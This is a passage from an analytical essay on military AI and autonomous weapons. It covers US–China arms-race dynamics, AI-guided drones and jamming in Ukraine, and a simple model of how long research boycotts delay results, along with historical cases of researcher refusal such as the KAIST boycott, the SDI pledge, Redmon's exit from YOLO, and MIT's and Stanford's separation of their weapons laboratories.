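Evidence of a Chinese response is weaker. According to Hicks and Sherman, Chinese commentators called Replicator "wishful thinking" and "a fantasy". A year after the launch, Chinese state television broadcast a half-hour programme about the American "conspiracy". The broadcast shows that Beijing was paying attention, but it is not evidence that China bought more drones in response.

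In September 2026 Hegseth went further and announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him explaining it mainly by what he called Ukraine's lesson, that an army needs a system built to adapt quickly. The command is supposed to begin work by October 2027. An internal memo called for a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command still needs legislation from Congress, although according to the memo Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress passed none.

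### Chinese and Russian plans

China announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. That goal covers the whole economy, and military-civil fusion is only one part of it. A 2019 Chinese defence white paper is more relevant because it predicted a shift towards "intelligent" warfare and accused the United States of intensifying competition among major countries and greatly increasing its military spending.

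Elsa Kania found in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) that careful study of American programmes had influenced the Chinese military's early thinking on AI. Those programmes included the Third Offset Strategy, which the Pentagon had begun in 2014 partly because Chinese and Russian missiles had improved so much. Replicator was in turn a response to China's growing forces, so the two countries have reacted to each other in the kind of sequence Richardson described. However, China does not publish what it spends on autonomous weapons, so nobody outside its government can tell how much faster it is building them because of American programmes.

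Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI would "become the ruler of the world". The war in Ukraine has influenced Russia's actions since then more than that ambition has. Ukraine set up a separate branch of its armed forces for drones in 2024, and Russia did the same in 2025.

The evidence therefore does not prove an arms race between the United States and China in Wallace's sense, though the case for one is much stronger than in 2021. American officials name China as a reason for buying these weapons, spending is growing quickly, and Chinese strategists study what the Americans do. There are still no figures showing that China is buying more autonomous weapons because of American purchases.

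### Whether talk of a race can start one

If states react to what they believe about each other, a mistaken belief can have real effects. In the late 1950s many American politicians thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By 1961 satellite photographs showed that it had only a handful, but the United States went on to deploy a thousand Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union later built up to similar numbers.

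Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warned that talk of an AI race could do similar damage whether or not a race existed. A government that thinks it is racing may neglect safety and regulation, and may come to see cooperation as losing. In Richardson's terms, race talk would raise k. They wanted AI researchers to describe the technology in terms that encouraged countries to cooperate. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) similarly called the idea of an AI arms race mistaken and said the idea itself created new risks.

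Hegseth, the defence secretary, has since spoken much as they feared. Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, quotes him as saying that military AI "is going to be a race" and that "speed wins". He added that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not quite do what people intend. His words show that he will accept more technical risk for the sake of speed, but they are not evidence that anyone has skipped a particular test.

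One can reply that rivals pay more attention to weapons and budgets than to speeches. If China is building autonomous weapons anyway, more careful language in Washington will not stop it. Officials may also mention a race because it helps them get money for things they already wanted, in which case the talk results from the spending rather than causing it. People can also use the same language to argue for restraint. The researchers who signed the 2015 open letter warned of an arms race because they wanted a ban.

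These replies are strongest when a rival's weapons are easy to see. When weapons depend on secret software, governments have to rely more on what other governments say about themselves, so careless talk probably matters more for autonomous weapons than it did for battleships.

### Jamming and the war in Ukraine

In Ukraine, the main pressure towards autonomy has come from the fighting itself. A small attack drone normally sends video to its pilot and receives commands by radio. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies, so the pilot loses the picture and the drone may crash or drift off course. The radio link can also fail without jamming when the drone descends behind a building or hill, often just before it reaches its target. The Institute for the Study of War reports that for about three years dense electronic warfare and air defences kept both sides from using aircraft or drones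 to cut off supplies behind the front.

Losing the radio link matters much less if the drone can steer itself for the last few hundred metres. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army needs one or two drones for each hit instead of about seven, which greatly reduces the cost.

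Both armies also get around jamming without autonomy, by flying drones that unreel a fibre-optic cable behind them. Jammers can't block a signal sent through the cable, but the cable adds weight and can snag. These drones still need pilots, who have become prime targets.

Each side in the war quickly counters what the other does. Drones led to jamming, which led to drones that could operate without a radio. Scharre compares this kind of competition to the evolution of predators and prey, in which both keep changing and neither may gain an advantage. The competition in this war is an arms race in the ordinary sense, but it began with an invasion, and both governments would be looking for better weapons regardless of what universities published.

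Each army is now testing weapons that leave the final choice of target to software. Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said Ukrainian forces had tried such systems in Russian-annexed Crimea, according to Meduza, and nobody has reported deaths from those tests. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* recounts a Wall Street Journal report of three Ukrainian drones that flew towards a Russian position at night and decided among themselves when to strike.

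The clearest case with known victims is still the July 2026 strike on the gas station in Zaporizhzhia, which killed Tetiana Bubynets, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The fullest account is Kramer's (2026) New York Times article, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*.

Nvidia confirmed from the reporters' photographs that two similar drones contained its Jetson Orin computers. The company said that it did not sell them in Russia but that resellers offered them widely. Ukrainian officials are still the source for what the software contained.

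The drone crashed early, so its flight does not show which object, if any, it had selected. The three people who died do not appear to have been its target. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called it "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects", a more modest description than most headlines gave. If the officials have read the code correctly, it was still an autonomous weapon. Bondar told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

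Human decisions were still largely responsible. Local air defence officials say that Russia has aimed these drones at pumps and tanks at gas stations, and at military recruitment centres. Luke Moffett, who has written a book on military AI, argues in *Faster, not wiser* (2026) that treating every fuel canister as a target is probably a war crime. The people who selected and trained the software would be responsible for that choice even if the drone had flown perfectly.

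Western export controls have not kept the computers out of Russian weapons. Ukrainian intelligence found another Jetson Orin in a new Russian cruise missile, with markings showing it was made in March 2025, three years into the restrictions, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

### What share can be traced to universities

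Nobody has measured how much of any build-up is due to university research, and an exact percentage would mean little. Research, rivalry and war work together, so removing any one of them might prevent much of the same growth. Timing helps to separate their effects. Good methods for detecting objects in live video were public by about 2016, but American spending on drones stayed modest for years afterwards. It rose steeply after the invasion of Ukraine and the growth of concern about China. If published research had been enough to start a race, spending would probably have risen sooner.

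Companies are also much more visible than universities in the programmes that followed. Replicator's managers considered more than 500 firms for contracts and chose over 30. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), a summary of New York Times reporting, lists officials, arms makers, programmers and investors among the people testing autonomy at the front. Europe may differ, since Carrer and colleagues describe public universities as "central" to EU-backed work on autonomous systems.

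Such lists understate what universities contributed earlier. Frank Wang, the founder of the Chinese drone company DJI, began by building flight controllers for model helicopters as a student at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. DJI now dominates the world market for small civilian drones, and Hicks and Sherman complain that American forces had to work around a supply chain it controlled. The company made small drones cheap and familiar, and both armies in Ukraine have used them. Part of today's build-up could therefore be traced to a student project in Hong Kong, but nobody at the university could have predicted that result or had much reason to stop the project.

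Of the factors in Richardson's model, universities have probably affected cost the most, by giving everyone free methods that would otherwise have been expensive to develop. Lower costs matter most when countries are already reacting to each other, so a paper that would have had little effect in 2016 could have a considerable effect in 2026.

If someone else would soon have published the same method, the two countries still settle at the same level of weapons, just slightly earlier. If the race never settles, the extra weapons they build in the meantime permanently add to their arsenals.

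## Boycotts and refusals by researchers

Researchers who object to weapons work can stop doing it themselves or stop cooperating with an institution that does it. AI researchers took the second approach when they boycotted KAIST in 2018, and within days the university made the promise they wanted. KAIST has expanded its defence research since then.

### The KAIST boycott

KAIST and Hanwha Systems opened their joint research centre on 20 February 2018. *Hanwha, KAIST to develop AI weapons* (Jun, 2018) reported that 25 KAIST researchers would take part and that the centre would start with four projects: an AI command system, navigation software for an unmanned submarine, an aviation training system and object-tracking software. A Hanwha official hoped to finish all four by the end of the year.

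None of these was plainly an autonomous weapon, though such a weapon could use object tracking. The more alarming details came from the background to Jun's article, which explained that AI weapons in general "would search for and eliminate targets without human control" and gave self-steering missiles, unmanned submarines and armed quadcopters as examples. Other journalists, including Meyer (2018) in *AI Experts Threaten to Boycott a University*, then presented these examples as the centre's own goals. KAIST's announcement was vaguer. The part that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) quoted in a letter to South Korea's foreign minister concerned research on "national defense incorporating artificial intelligence". But Park (2018) reported in *Global AI experts boycott KAIST over 'killer robots'* that Hanwha Systems' chief executive had talked of combining AI with existing "weapons systems",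 so researchers had good reason to ask what the centre was for.

Toby Walsh wrote to KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, in early March. He proposed a boycott after two weeks without an answer, according to Stuart Russell in Hsu's *Boycott Threat Terminated 'Killer Robot' Project*. The signatories, who included the machine learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, said they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or contribute to any research project with it. KAIST had 60 professors working on AI, so the boycott would also have hurt many people who had nothing to do with the defence centre.

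The boycotters also objected to Hanwha as a partner because it made cluster munitions, which are prohibited by a UN convention that South Korea has not joined. A Hanwha Systems spokesman replied that another company in the group, Hanwha Corporation, made the munitions.

Shin replied, in Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over ‘killer robot’ fears* (2018), that the centre would develop algorithms for logistics, unmanned navigation and aviation training, and that KAIST would educate the researchers and give advice. He did not mention the command system or object tracking, but he promised that KAIST would do no research on autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control. The signatories ended the boycott on 9 April.

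### What KAIST and Hanwha have done since

The promise ruled out one kind of weapon. KAIST kept the centre and the contract, and while the boycott was still on, it announced that it would continue its defence research and its work with Hanwha. The signatories gained no inspection rights. Russell told Hsu that the promise was "the best we could hope for" unless KAIST repudiated the contract, and that many signatories wanted to monitor its work. *KAIST launches ethics subcommittee on AI* (Jun, 2018) reports that in June KAIST, having just set up the subcommittee, invited Walsh to speak at a workshop on AI ethics.

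KAIST's cooperation with Hanwha soon grew. In August 2020, Hanwha Systems and KAIST's graduate school of AI agreed to do joint research, and the company promised the school's students preference for internships and jobs, as Lee reported in *Hanwha Systems Signs MOU with KAIST for AI Research Collaboration*. In July 2023, a sister company, Hanwha Aerospace, opened a centre at KAIST for self-driving military vehicles. The centre's tasks include finding a route over rough ground and estimating the vehicle's position despite jamming, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Aero Partners with KAIST to Develop Autonomous Driving Technology*.

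Three years later South Korea's arms procurement agency chose Hanwha Aerospace's Arion-SMET, an unmanned vehicle for carrying supplies, scouting and evacuating the wounded, according to the OECD's *South Korea Selects Hanwha Aerospace for Military AI Unmanned Ground Vehicle Project* (2026). Hanwha was already collecting driving data with the vehicle when the KAIST centre opened, but it is unclear whether it uses anything KAIST developed.

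Some of KAIST's other work is closer to combat. It runs a research centre for military swarms, where it works with the missile maker LIG Nex1 on interception and on combat that combines crewed and uncrewed systems. In July 2025 they agreed to set up another centre, for autonomous defence systems, according to The Asia Business Daily's *KAIST and LIG Nex1 to Collaborate*. The defence ministry is planning five AI hubs around the country, and KAIST will support the one in Daejeon, which will work on AI agents (Jhoo, 2026, *Korea unveils 1st defense AI center to power next-generation combat systems*). One of the ministry's motives is a shrinking pool of young conscripts, which a university boycott does not address.

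Hanwha Systems has pursued at least two of the four original subjects. In November 2020 a state defence agency picked it as preferred bidder for an AI command project with a budget of 15 billion won, according to Yang's *Hanwha Systems Develops Korea's First Defense AI Advisor*. In 2023 it won a contract for a prototype of a very large unmanned submarine. *Hanwha Systems Begins Development of Future Navy's Core 'Extra-Large Unmanned Underwater Vehicle'*, in The Asia Business Daily, puts the contract's value at about 25 billion won. In July 2025 the company signed an agreement with KAIST, Seoul National University and others on AI for air defence that would help commanders choose weapons, according to the same newspaper's *Hanwha Systems Forms Academia-Industry Partnership for "Sovereign AI" Development*.

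On 1 December 2026 Hanwha Systems announced a larger contract, to develop a military language model by May 2030. The system will combine drone and satellite images, radio traffic and radar signals, and recommend weapons or plans of action to commanders. KAIST is not among the partners named in *한화시스템, 전장 판단 돕는 국방 특화 AI 개발…2030년까지 구축* (류, 2026).

None of this clearly breaks KAIST's promise. A system that recommends a weapon still leaves the decision to a commander, and KAIST never ruled out autonomous weapons over which people keep meaningful control, a term whose meaning remains unsettled. It is hard to name a weapon that the boycott stopped, because KAIST denied having planned one. But the boycott did make a leading university accept in public that some weapons research is off limits. Bengio thought such boycotts were worth doing "even if it does not work all the time", mainly because they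 teach people and governments about the moral questions.

### The pledge against Star Wars

American scientists refused on a much larger scale in the 1980s. In 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a shield against nuclear missiles that critics called Star Wars. The programme's managers began recruiting university scientists in the spring of 1985. They received some three thousand inquiries and described the academic response as "immediate and overwhelming". Scientists at Cornell and the University of Illinois responded by pledging "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds".

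Their reasons were partly political. They argued in the text, which the American Physical Society reproduces, that taking part would lend their institutions' names to the programme just when it was seeking support in Congress. The Cornell physicist David Mermin told Physics Today that no disclaimer could cancel the "implicit scientific endorsement" in every application for funding.

By October 1985 the pledge had reached more than 40 campuses, and at 12 of them most of the physics faculty had signed, according to The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985). At Princeton, 75 per cent of the physicists and 60 per cent of the mathematicians signed (NZPA-Reuter's *Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’*). A year into the campaign the organisers had about 6,500 signatures, 3,700 from faculty members and 2,800 from graduate students. The signers included 57 per cent of the faculty in the country's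 top 20 physics departments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*. British scientists organised a similar pledge, and 545 of the 1,051 scientists in the departments it reached had signed by November 1986, according to Physics Today's *Hundreds of British scientists pledge to boycott SDI research*.

People may sign a petition because their colleagues are watching. To get round this, the Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, paid for a telephone poll of 549 randomly chosen physicists. Physics Today (1986) reported that they opposed the programme by nearly two to one. The signatures therefore probably reflected real opinion.

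The programme did not run short of researchers. In the first months of 1986, the part that worked with universities received 3,000 proposals and could fund only a tenth of them. Even if half the applicants had withdrawn, there would still have been five for every grant. James Ionson, the programme's chief scientist, said the pledge would have no impact because most signatories worked in irrelevant fields. He had an interest in playing down the pledge, and not everyone who refused worked in an irrelevant field. Eight computer scientists at Berkeley made a similar promise in Thompson, Lawler and colleagues' *Statement on Star Wars, UC Berkeley CS Division, 1985*, and reliable software was one of the hardest problems in building the shield.

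SDI's budget more than doubled, from $1.62 billion in fiscal 1985 to $3.53 billion in 1987. But the figures in Physics Today's *SDI* also show that Congress granted a smaller share of the administration's request, 65 per cent for 1987 compared with 81 per cent for 1985. Scribner's *The SDI 'Quick Fix' Is Fading Fast* attributes the later cuts to doubts about the technology and a dispute over the treaty limiting missile defences. John Kogut, who helped organise the pledge to refuse SDI money, claims in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program* that the campaign persuaded many members of Congress. It may have, but scientists were also publishing technical criticism of SDI at the time, and nobody can separate the effects of the two. The pledge probably mattered more because it showed Congress that scientists objected than because it deprived SDI of researchers.

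Some opponents of SDI disliked the pledge. Jack Ruina, an engineering professor at MIT, had deep concerns about the programme but argued in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* that colleagues should not press one another about whose money to accept. His objection applies more strongly to the KAIST boycott, because Walsh and his colleagues threatened to stop working with researchers at KAIST, whereas the SDI signatories gave up money they might have received themselves.

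### Joseph Redmon and YOLO

Joseph Redmon acted alone when he quit computer-vision research, after his work was already public. He had developed the YOLO object detector as a doctoral student, partly with money from the US Office of Naval Research. In their 2018 paper on its third version, he and Ali Farhadi wondered what people would do with such detectors and joked uneasily about military funding. In February 2020 Redmon announced on Twitter that he had stopped because the "military applications and privacy concerns eventually became impossible to ignore".

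Two months later Alexey Bochkovskiy, who already maintained a popular version of the code, published YOLOv4 with two researchers in Taiwan. It was faster and more accurate than Redmon's last version. In June a company called Ultralytics released YOLOv5, and companies and universities have produced many more versions since.

Redmon could not withdraw code that thousands of people had copied. Refusing to publish the first version of YOLO in 2015 might have made more difference, but perhaps not much. About six months after YOLO appeared, researchers at the University of North Carolina, Google and elsewhere published SSD, a detector of comparable speed, so his refusal might have delayed fast object detection by only about that long.

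### How long a withdrawal delays a result

A simple model shows why delays caused by boycotts are usually short. Suppose n groups are working independently on the same method, each with the same constant success rate of r per year. The rates add up, so the expected wait for the first success is 1/(nr) years. If k groups withdraw, it becomes 1/((n − k)r) years. With r = 0.1, a group working alone would need ten years on average.

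| Groups at the start | Groups that withdraw | Wait before | Wait after | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.50 years | 0.53 years | About 10 days |
| 20 | 10 | 0.50 years | 1 year | 6 months |
| 2 | 1 | 5 years | 10 years | 5 years |

The delay from one withdrawal is 1/(n(n − 1)r), so doubling the number of groups cuts it to about a quarter. Each successive withdrawal also adds more delay than the one before. When ten of the 20 groups leave one after another, the first adds about 10 days to the wait and the tenth about 33. Refusing may therefore be worthwhile once nine other groups have left, even if it is pointless for a researcher acting alone.

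These results depend on the groups being equal and independent, and on nobody replacing those who leave. If the sponsor gives the money to an equally good group that was not already working on the problem, there is no delay. SDI was roughly in this position, with ten applicants for each grant.

A withdrawal causes a longer delay when expertise is scarce. If one of the 20 groups is ten times as productive as each of the others, its withdrawal delays the result by about 66 days instead of 10. Other groups may also rely on the published work of the group that withdraws. If losing an ordinary group makes the remaining 19 each 10 per cent less productive, the delay is about a month.

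A research group's refusal can have more effect through the norm it sets than through the loss of the group's own work. If the refusal persuades five other groups to leave, the result is delayed by about 78 days, mostly because those five left. A norm can also keep a sponsor from finding replacements.

The model covers only the wait for a discovery, and a later discovery need not mean a later weapon.

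### What AI researchers think of military work

Whether a refusal spreads depends partly on how many researchers already agree with it. In 2019 Baobao Zhang, Markus Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences, reporting the results in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Fifty-eight per cent strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but far fewer objected to work on military logistics. Only about one in six of those invited responded, so people with strong views may be overrepresented.

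In 2020, CSET researchers asked 160 AI professionals in American industry how they felt about working on Pentagon-funded research. About three-quarters were positive or neutral. Interesting problems and access to unusual resources attracted them most, while discomfort with how the Pentagon would use the results discouraged them.

The two surveys are compatible, since many researchers would accept military money but not work on a weapon that selects its own targets. KAIST promised to respect a similar limit. But both surveys predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which may have changed many minds, and survey answers are only a rough guide to what people would do if their jobs depended on it.

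A norm against weapons work can weaken, as it did at Google. In 2018 almost 4,000 of its employees signed a petition against a contract to do AI work for the Pentagon, and the company reportedly decided not to renew it, as Jun noted at the time. Other contractors, including the software company Palantir, continued the project. In February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons. This is evidence about the company's management, not its researchers, but it suggests that the protest had no lasting effect on company policy.

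### The moral case for taking part

Some people join weapons research because they fear what will happen if an enemy wins. Bridger (2011) recounts in *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research* that Victor Weisskopf, a refugee physicist, worked on the atomic bomb because he was grateful to the United States and feared that Nazi Germany would build one first. A Ukrainian engineer who helps drones withstand jamming today has a similar reason. Refusing to do such work also harms people if it leaves them without a defence.

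Deterrence extends this argument to peacetime. Edward Teller wanted the United States to develop the hydrogen bomb because he thought someone would, and he preferred it to be his own country. But rivals can reason the same way, which leads back to the security dilemma.

Careful researchers might also make weapons safer. Someone who worries that a detector will mistake a bus for a troop carrier is a good person to test it, and if everyone with such worries leaves, the army will rely on people who worry less. In response to the stronger claim that robots could behave more ethically than soldiers, Walsh told Times Higher Education that hackers can break into any program, so "bad actors" would remove its safeguards. That is a good reason not to count on ethical software, but a weaker objection to testing for accidental errors.

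Researchers who take part in military research can also gain influence. Physicists who had worked on the bomb later advised Presidents Eisenhower and Kennedy, and helped secure the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests. But attempts at influence often fail. During the Vietnam War, the chemist George Kistiakowsky helped design an electronic barrier that he hoped would reduce the fighting. He resigned quietly after military leaders used the research for the opposite purpose.

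Working on a weapon can also weaken a researcher's objections to it. Weisskopf recalled that his misgivings faded as he became absorbed in the bomb's technical problems, and that after Germany's surrender "the thought of quitting did not even cross my mind". Researchers who plan to stay only while they can do some good may therefore be poor judges of when to leave.

### Refusing without changing the outcome

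Some researchers who work on weapons argue that the weapon will be built anyway. Even if it will, particular people can affect when. The physicist Eugene Wigner said that the hydrogen bomb would have existed by 1960 even if Edward Teller had never been born. The United States tested its first full-scale hydrogen device in 1952, so on Wigner's estimate, Teller's absence could have delayed the bomb by up to eight years.

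Often, though, a refusal will delay nothing, which raises the question of whether it is still worth making. The philosopher Bernard Williams described such a case in 1973. George, a chemist who badly needs a job, gets an offer from a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he declines, a keener chemist will take the post and do the work faster. Anyone who judges only by results should tell George to accept. Williams thought this advice overlooked George's special responsibility for his own actions and treated his deepest convictions as just one more factor to weigh.

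Russell made a similar comparison when he explained the KAIST boycott to Hsu, saying that doctors have a strict policy against taking part in executions. Doctors can think this policy right even though executions continue without them. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had declined to work on the atomic bomb, despaired after Hiroshima because he did "not know how to publish work without making it available for the strongest hands".

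Like John Forge's case against war research, this defence of refusal does not depend on whether refusing slows an arms race. But it does not justify a boycott, because George's conscience is a reason for him to decline the job, not a reason to punish a colleague who accepts it.

Wiener and his generation mostly saw weapons research as a matter for each scientist's conscience. By the end of the 1960s, students and younger scientists were protesting against the universities themselves, and at MIT they targeted whole laboratories.

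## Separating weapons laboratories from universities

A university can give up or sell the laboratory that does its weapons work, or keep it and run it separately, with its own staff, site and secrecy rules. MIT did both after the protests of 1969. It gave up one large defence laboratory, which went on designing guidance systems for nuclear missiles, and kept another, which it still runs.

### The protests at MIT

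Charles Stark Draper, an MIT engineer and pilot, founded the Instrumentation Laboratory in the early 1930s. It specialised in inertial navigation, which tracks a vehicle's position without any outside signal. Gyroscopes measure changes in direction and accelerometers measure changes in speed, and a computer uses these measurements to calculate the vehicle's position from a known starting point. Missile designers liked the method because an enemy cannot jam it. The laboratory designed guidance for the navy's Polaris and Poseidon missiles and for the Apollo spacecraft, according to its own history, *Draper at 25* (Morgan, O'Connor and Hoag, 1998). At the height of Apollo it had more than 2,000 employees, half of them on space contracts.

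MIT also ran Lincoln Laboratory, which worked on radar and other military electronics. The Boston Globe (1971) reported that the two laboratories together received about $120 million a year from the government, more than twice as much as the campus. Yet MIT's administrators had almost no control over which projects the laboratories took on, according to Time's *Universities*.

On 4 March 1969, students and faculty at MIT stopped research for a day in protest. A student-led group focused on the Poseidon missile, arguing that it would escalate the arms race because each one would carry several warheads that could hit separate targets. In April the group demanded a halt to all weapons research. MIT's president, Howard Johnson, refused, but appointed a 22-member panel to review both laboratories.

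The panel's chairman, William Pounds, was dean of MIT's business school. In a 2009 MIT interview, *William F. Pounds*, he recalled that the panel met for 36 days and concluded that MIT should keep both laboratories. Pounds did not ask the members to agree on their reasons. Some thought the work served the country, while others, including radicals, thought it was evil but feared that it would continue elsewhere with less supervision.

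The panel accepted research and a good deal of development, but not manufacturing, installation or testing. Every member judged Poseidon too far advanced for a university laboratory. They disagreed about vertical-takeoff aircraft. Most members defended them as a way to speed up travel between cities. The linguist Noam Chomsky replied that armies would use them mainly against insurgents, Time reported. The panel agreed more easily on how close a project was to a finished weapon than on how it might eventually be used.

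### The decision to separate

That autumn MIT's governing board ruled out new work on systems "intended for operational deployment as military weapons". Draper challenged the policy and soon lost his post as director. He told The New York Times, "I was fired," though The Harvard Crimson's *M. I. T. Lab Head Draper Retires Following Shift in Research Policy* (1969) called it a retirement.

Johnson gave both laboratories a year to show that they could work within the new policy. A committee reviewed each of their proposals and delayed the Instrumentation Laboratory's bid to design guidance for the navy's next missile, Trident I. In May 1970 Johnson announced that Lincoln's programmes complied with the policy, but that MIT would give up the Instrumentation Laboratory because its programmes did not.

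Pounds remembered the laboratory choosing to leave, but MIT's *Report of the President for the Academic Year 1970-1971* (1972) supports the account that Johnson made the decision, and it is better evidence than a forty-year-old memory. Both accounts describe the same underlying conflict. The navy wanted one team to design a guidance system, build prototypes, test them in flight and support the system once it was on submarines, but a laboratory that had to stop before testing could not do all of this.

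### Draper Laboratory's missile work

The laboratory took its founder's name in 1970 and became an independent non-profit corporation on 1 July 1973. In 1970–71, its first year as a separate division of MIT, it spent $46 million, about 8 per cent less than the year before. It had 1,714 people, including students, down about 10 per cent. It is unclear whether the separation caused these declines, because NASA was also cutting its funding as Apollo wound down.

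The people who planned the separation wanted to keep the laboratory intact, under an arrangement that its staff and military sponsors would accept. The Pentagon's head of research helped them. All the government contracts passed from MIT to the new corporation.

The navy made the laboratory responsible for Trident I's guidance in 1971, while the laboratory still belonged to MIT, and the missile entered service in 1979. The laboratory later designed guidance for the air force's MX missile, which could carry up to ten warheads, and for Trident II. In 1988 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, commissioned it to develop autonomous undersea vehicles. The laboratory had slightly over 2,000 full-time employees that year but only 1,104 by 1995, because Trident II was finished and the end of the Cold War had reduced defence spending.

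Independence even made some of this work easier. The laboratory no longer needed MIT's approval for its decisions, and it could charge a fee on its contracts and spend the money on its own research.

The separation does not appear to have delayed any missile. The only recorded delay, to the Trident I proposal, happened while MIT still had some control over the laboratory. That gives some support to the panel members who preferred supervision to separation. But MIT had hardly used its control before 1969, and if it had kept refusing, the navy could have looked for another contractor.

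After the separation, MIT no longer approved missile contracts, and it gave up about $5 million a year that the laboratory had contributed to MIT's general costs. But many personal ties survived, and Pounds thought that "things went on almost just the same". Wiltshire reported in *Draper Lab Retains MIT Connection* that a third of the laboratory's directors were affiliated with MIT in 1979 and that more than 300 MIT students had worked, studied or done research there in a single year. In its catalogue, MIT told students that the laboratory worked on guidance for "aerospace and marine vehicles", while the laboratory named Trident and cruise missiles in its own annual report. By 1998, according to Morgan and colleagues, 725 MIT graduate students had completed degrees as Draper Fellows.

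### Why MIT kept Lincoln

Lincoln met MIT's standard because it developed military technology without designing weapons for deployment. The standard concerned how close the work was to a weapon, not how useful it was in war. Lincoln's radar for finding Viet Cong fighters hidden in the jungle was directly useful in Vietnam, whereas the Poseidon missile played no part in that war.

Lincoln Laboratory's spending fell from $64 million to $59 million in the fiscal year after the protests, but MIT already expected it to recover to $70 million the next year. By 1986 spending was $240 million, and the laboratory had little daily contact with MIT's faculty or students, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). A committee that MIT formed that year found that the Star Wars programme paid for a minor fraction of campus research but a major fraction of Lincoln's, MIT News reported. MIT was therefore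 taking a good deal of Star Wars money through Lincoln while thousands of academics were pledging to refuse it. The committee warned that accepting Pentagon money may imply support for Pentagon policies. MIT manages the laboratory and receives its contracts, so it can hardly disown Lincoln's work.

Separating a weapons laboratory from a university does more to protect teaching. Johnson recalled being surprised, in his early days at MIT, to find that some students' theses were classified. In 2002 a committee chaired by Sheila Widnall, a former secretary of the air force, recommended that MIT allow no classified research on campus and never require a student to have a security clearance for a thesis. *In the Public Interest*, the committee's report (Chan, Friedman and colleagues, 2002), reaffirmed a long-standing policy of openness. MIT can be strict about the campus partly because its researchers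 can do classified work at Lincoln Laboratory, in the suburb of Lexington.

### Stanford sells its research institute

Stanford University founded the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in 1946 to do contract research for industry. Industry did not pay enough to cover the costs, so a new director sought military contracts. By 1965 these brought in about 64 per cent of SRI's revenue, according to Leslie (1993) in *The Cold War and American Science*. Some of the work concerned chemical weapons and methods of fighting insurgents in South-East Asia.

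In April 1969 protesters occupied an electronics laboratory on the Stanford campus for nine days. The faculty senate then effectively banned classified research at the university, and in May the trustees decided to give up SRI. Most members of a committee of faculty and students had wanted to sell SRI to itself on condition that it stay out of chemical weapons, counterinsurgency and other "morally offensive" research. The trustees refused to impose conditions, which they thought would cripple a first-rate laboratory.

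The protesters wanted Stanford to keep SRI and redirect it to peaceful work, and they planned a newspaper advertisement warning buyers that SRI was "a Bad Risk", according to A3M Reunion's *Historical Archive*, a collection of documents from the movement. They saw that a sale would end the university's power over the research as well as its responsibility for it. Stanford also kept a financial interest, because SRI was to pay the university 1 per cent of its revenue each year, up to a total of $25 million. At SRI's 1969 revenue, that came to about $580,000 a year, and the payments would grow if SRI won more military contracts.

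The ban on classified research moved some work off campus without ending it. Stanford's electronics laboratories held about $2 million in classified contracts that were no longer allowed under the ban. When one of these laboratories closed, 25 of its staff moved to SRI and took $800,000 in contracts with them.

SRI became independent in 1970 and changed its name to SRI International in 1977, according to the Online Archive of California. It remained an important centre for military-funded AI. In the early 2000s, it worked with the University of Washington on a DARPA project in which about a hundred small robots mapped and searched a building together. A university without a weapons laboratory could still contribute to such work as a partner.

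### The Mansfield Amendment

In late 1969 Congress tried to separate military from civilian research through the budget. An amendment by Mike Mansfield, the Senate Democratic leader, barred the Pentagon from funding research without a "direct and apparent relationship" to a specific military function. Mansfield wanted civilian agencies, above all the National Science Foundation, to support general science. His amendment therefore restricted Pentagon funding for general science rather than for the military work closest to a weapon, which MIT had turned away.

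The strict rule lasted only a year. Its replacement let the secretary of defense support research that might be relevant to a military mission. MIT reported in 1971 that the effect had been "less than feared". The clearest harm on its campus was to a laboratory for research with powerful magnets, which lost its air force support and survived on a small grant from the National Science Foundation.

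The result of a test of military relevance also depends on who describes the research. Leslie reports that Stanford students compared about a hundred Pentagon contracts with the professors' accounts of them, and that the professors described fundamental questions while the sponsors described military uses. The army's chief scientist told the students that basic research, "like beauty, is in the eye of the beholder". If both descriptions of a project are true, the researchers can often pass the test by rewriting the application.

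ARPA, as DARPA was then called, was the main sponsor of computer science, and it continued to fund AI. In 1971 it began a five-year programme on computers that understand speech, and the first laboratories it funded included Carnegie Mellon University, Lincoln and SRI. During the 1970s it asked AI researchers for more practical military results, and it let the speech programme end in 1976 without a successor. Disappointing results and a sceptical new director, George Heilmeier, probably contributed to this change at least as much as the Mansfield Amendment, which people often blame. Congress had relaxed the amendment years earlier. To the extent that the amendment influenced AI, it pushed researchers who kept their military grants towards weapons.

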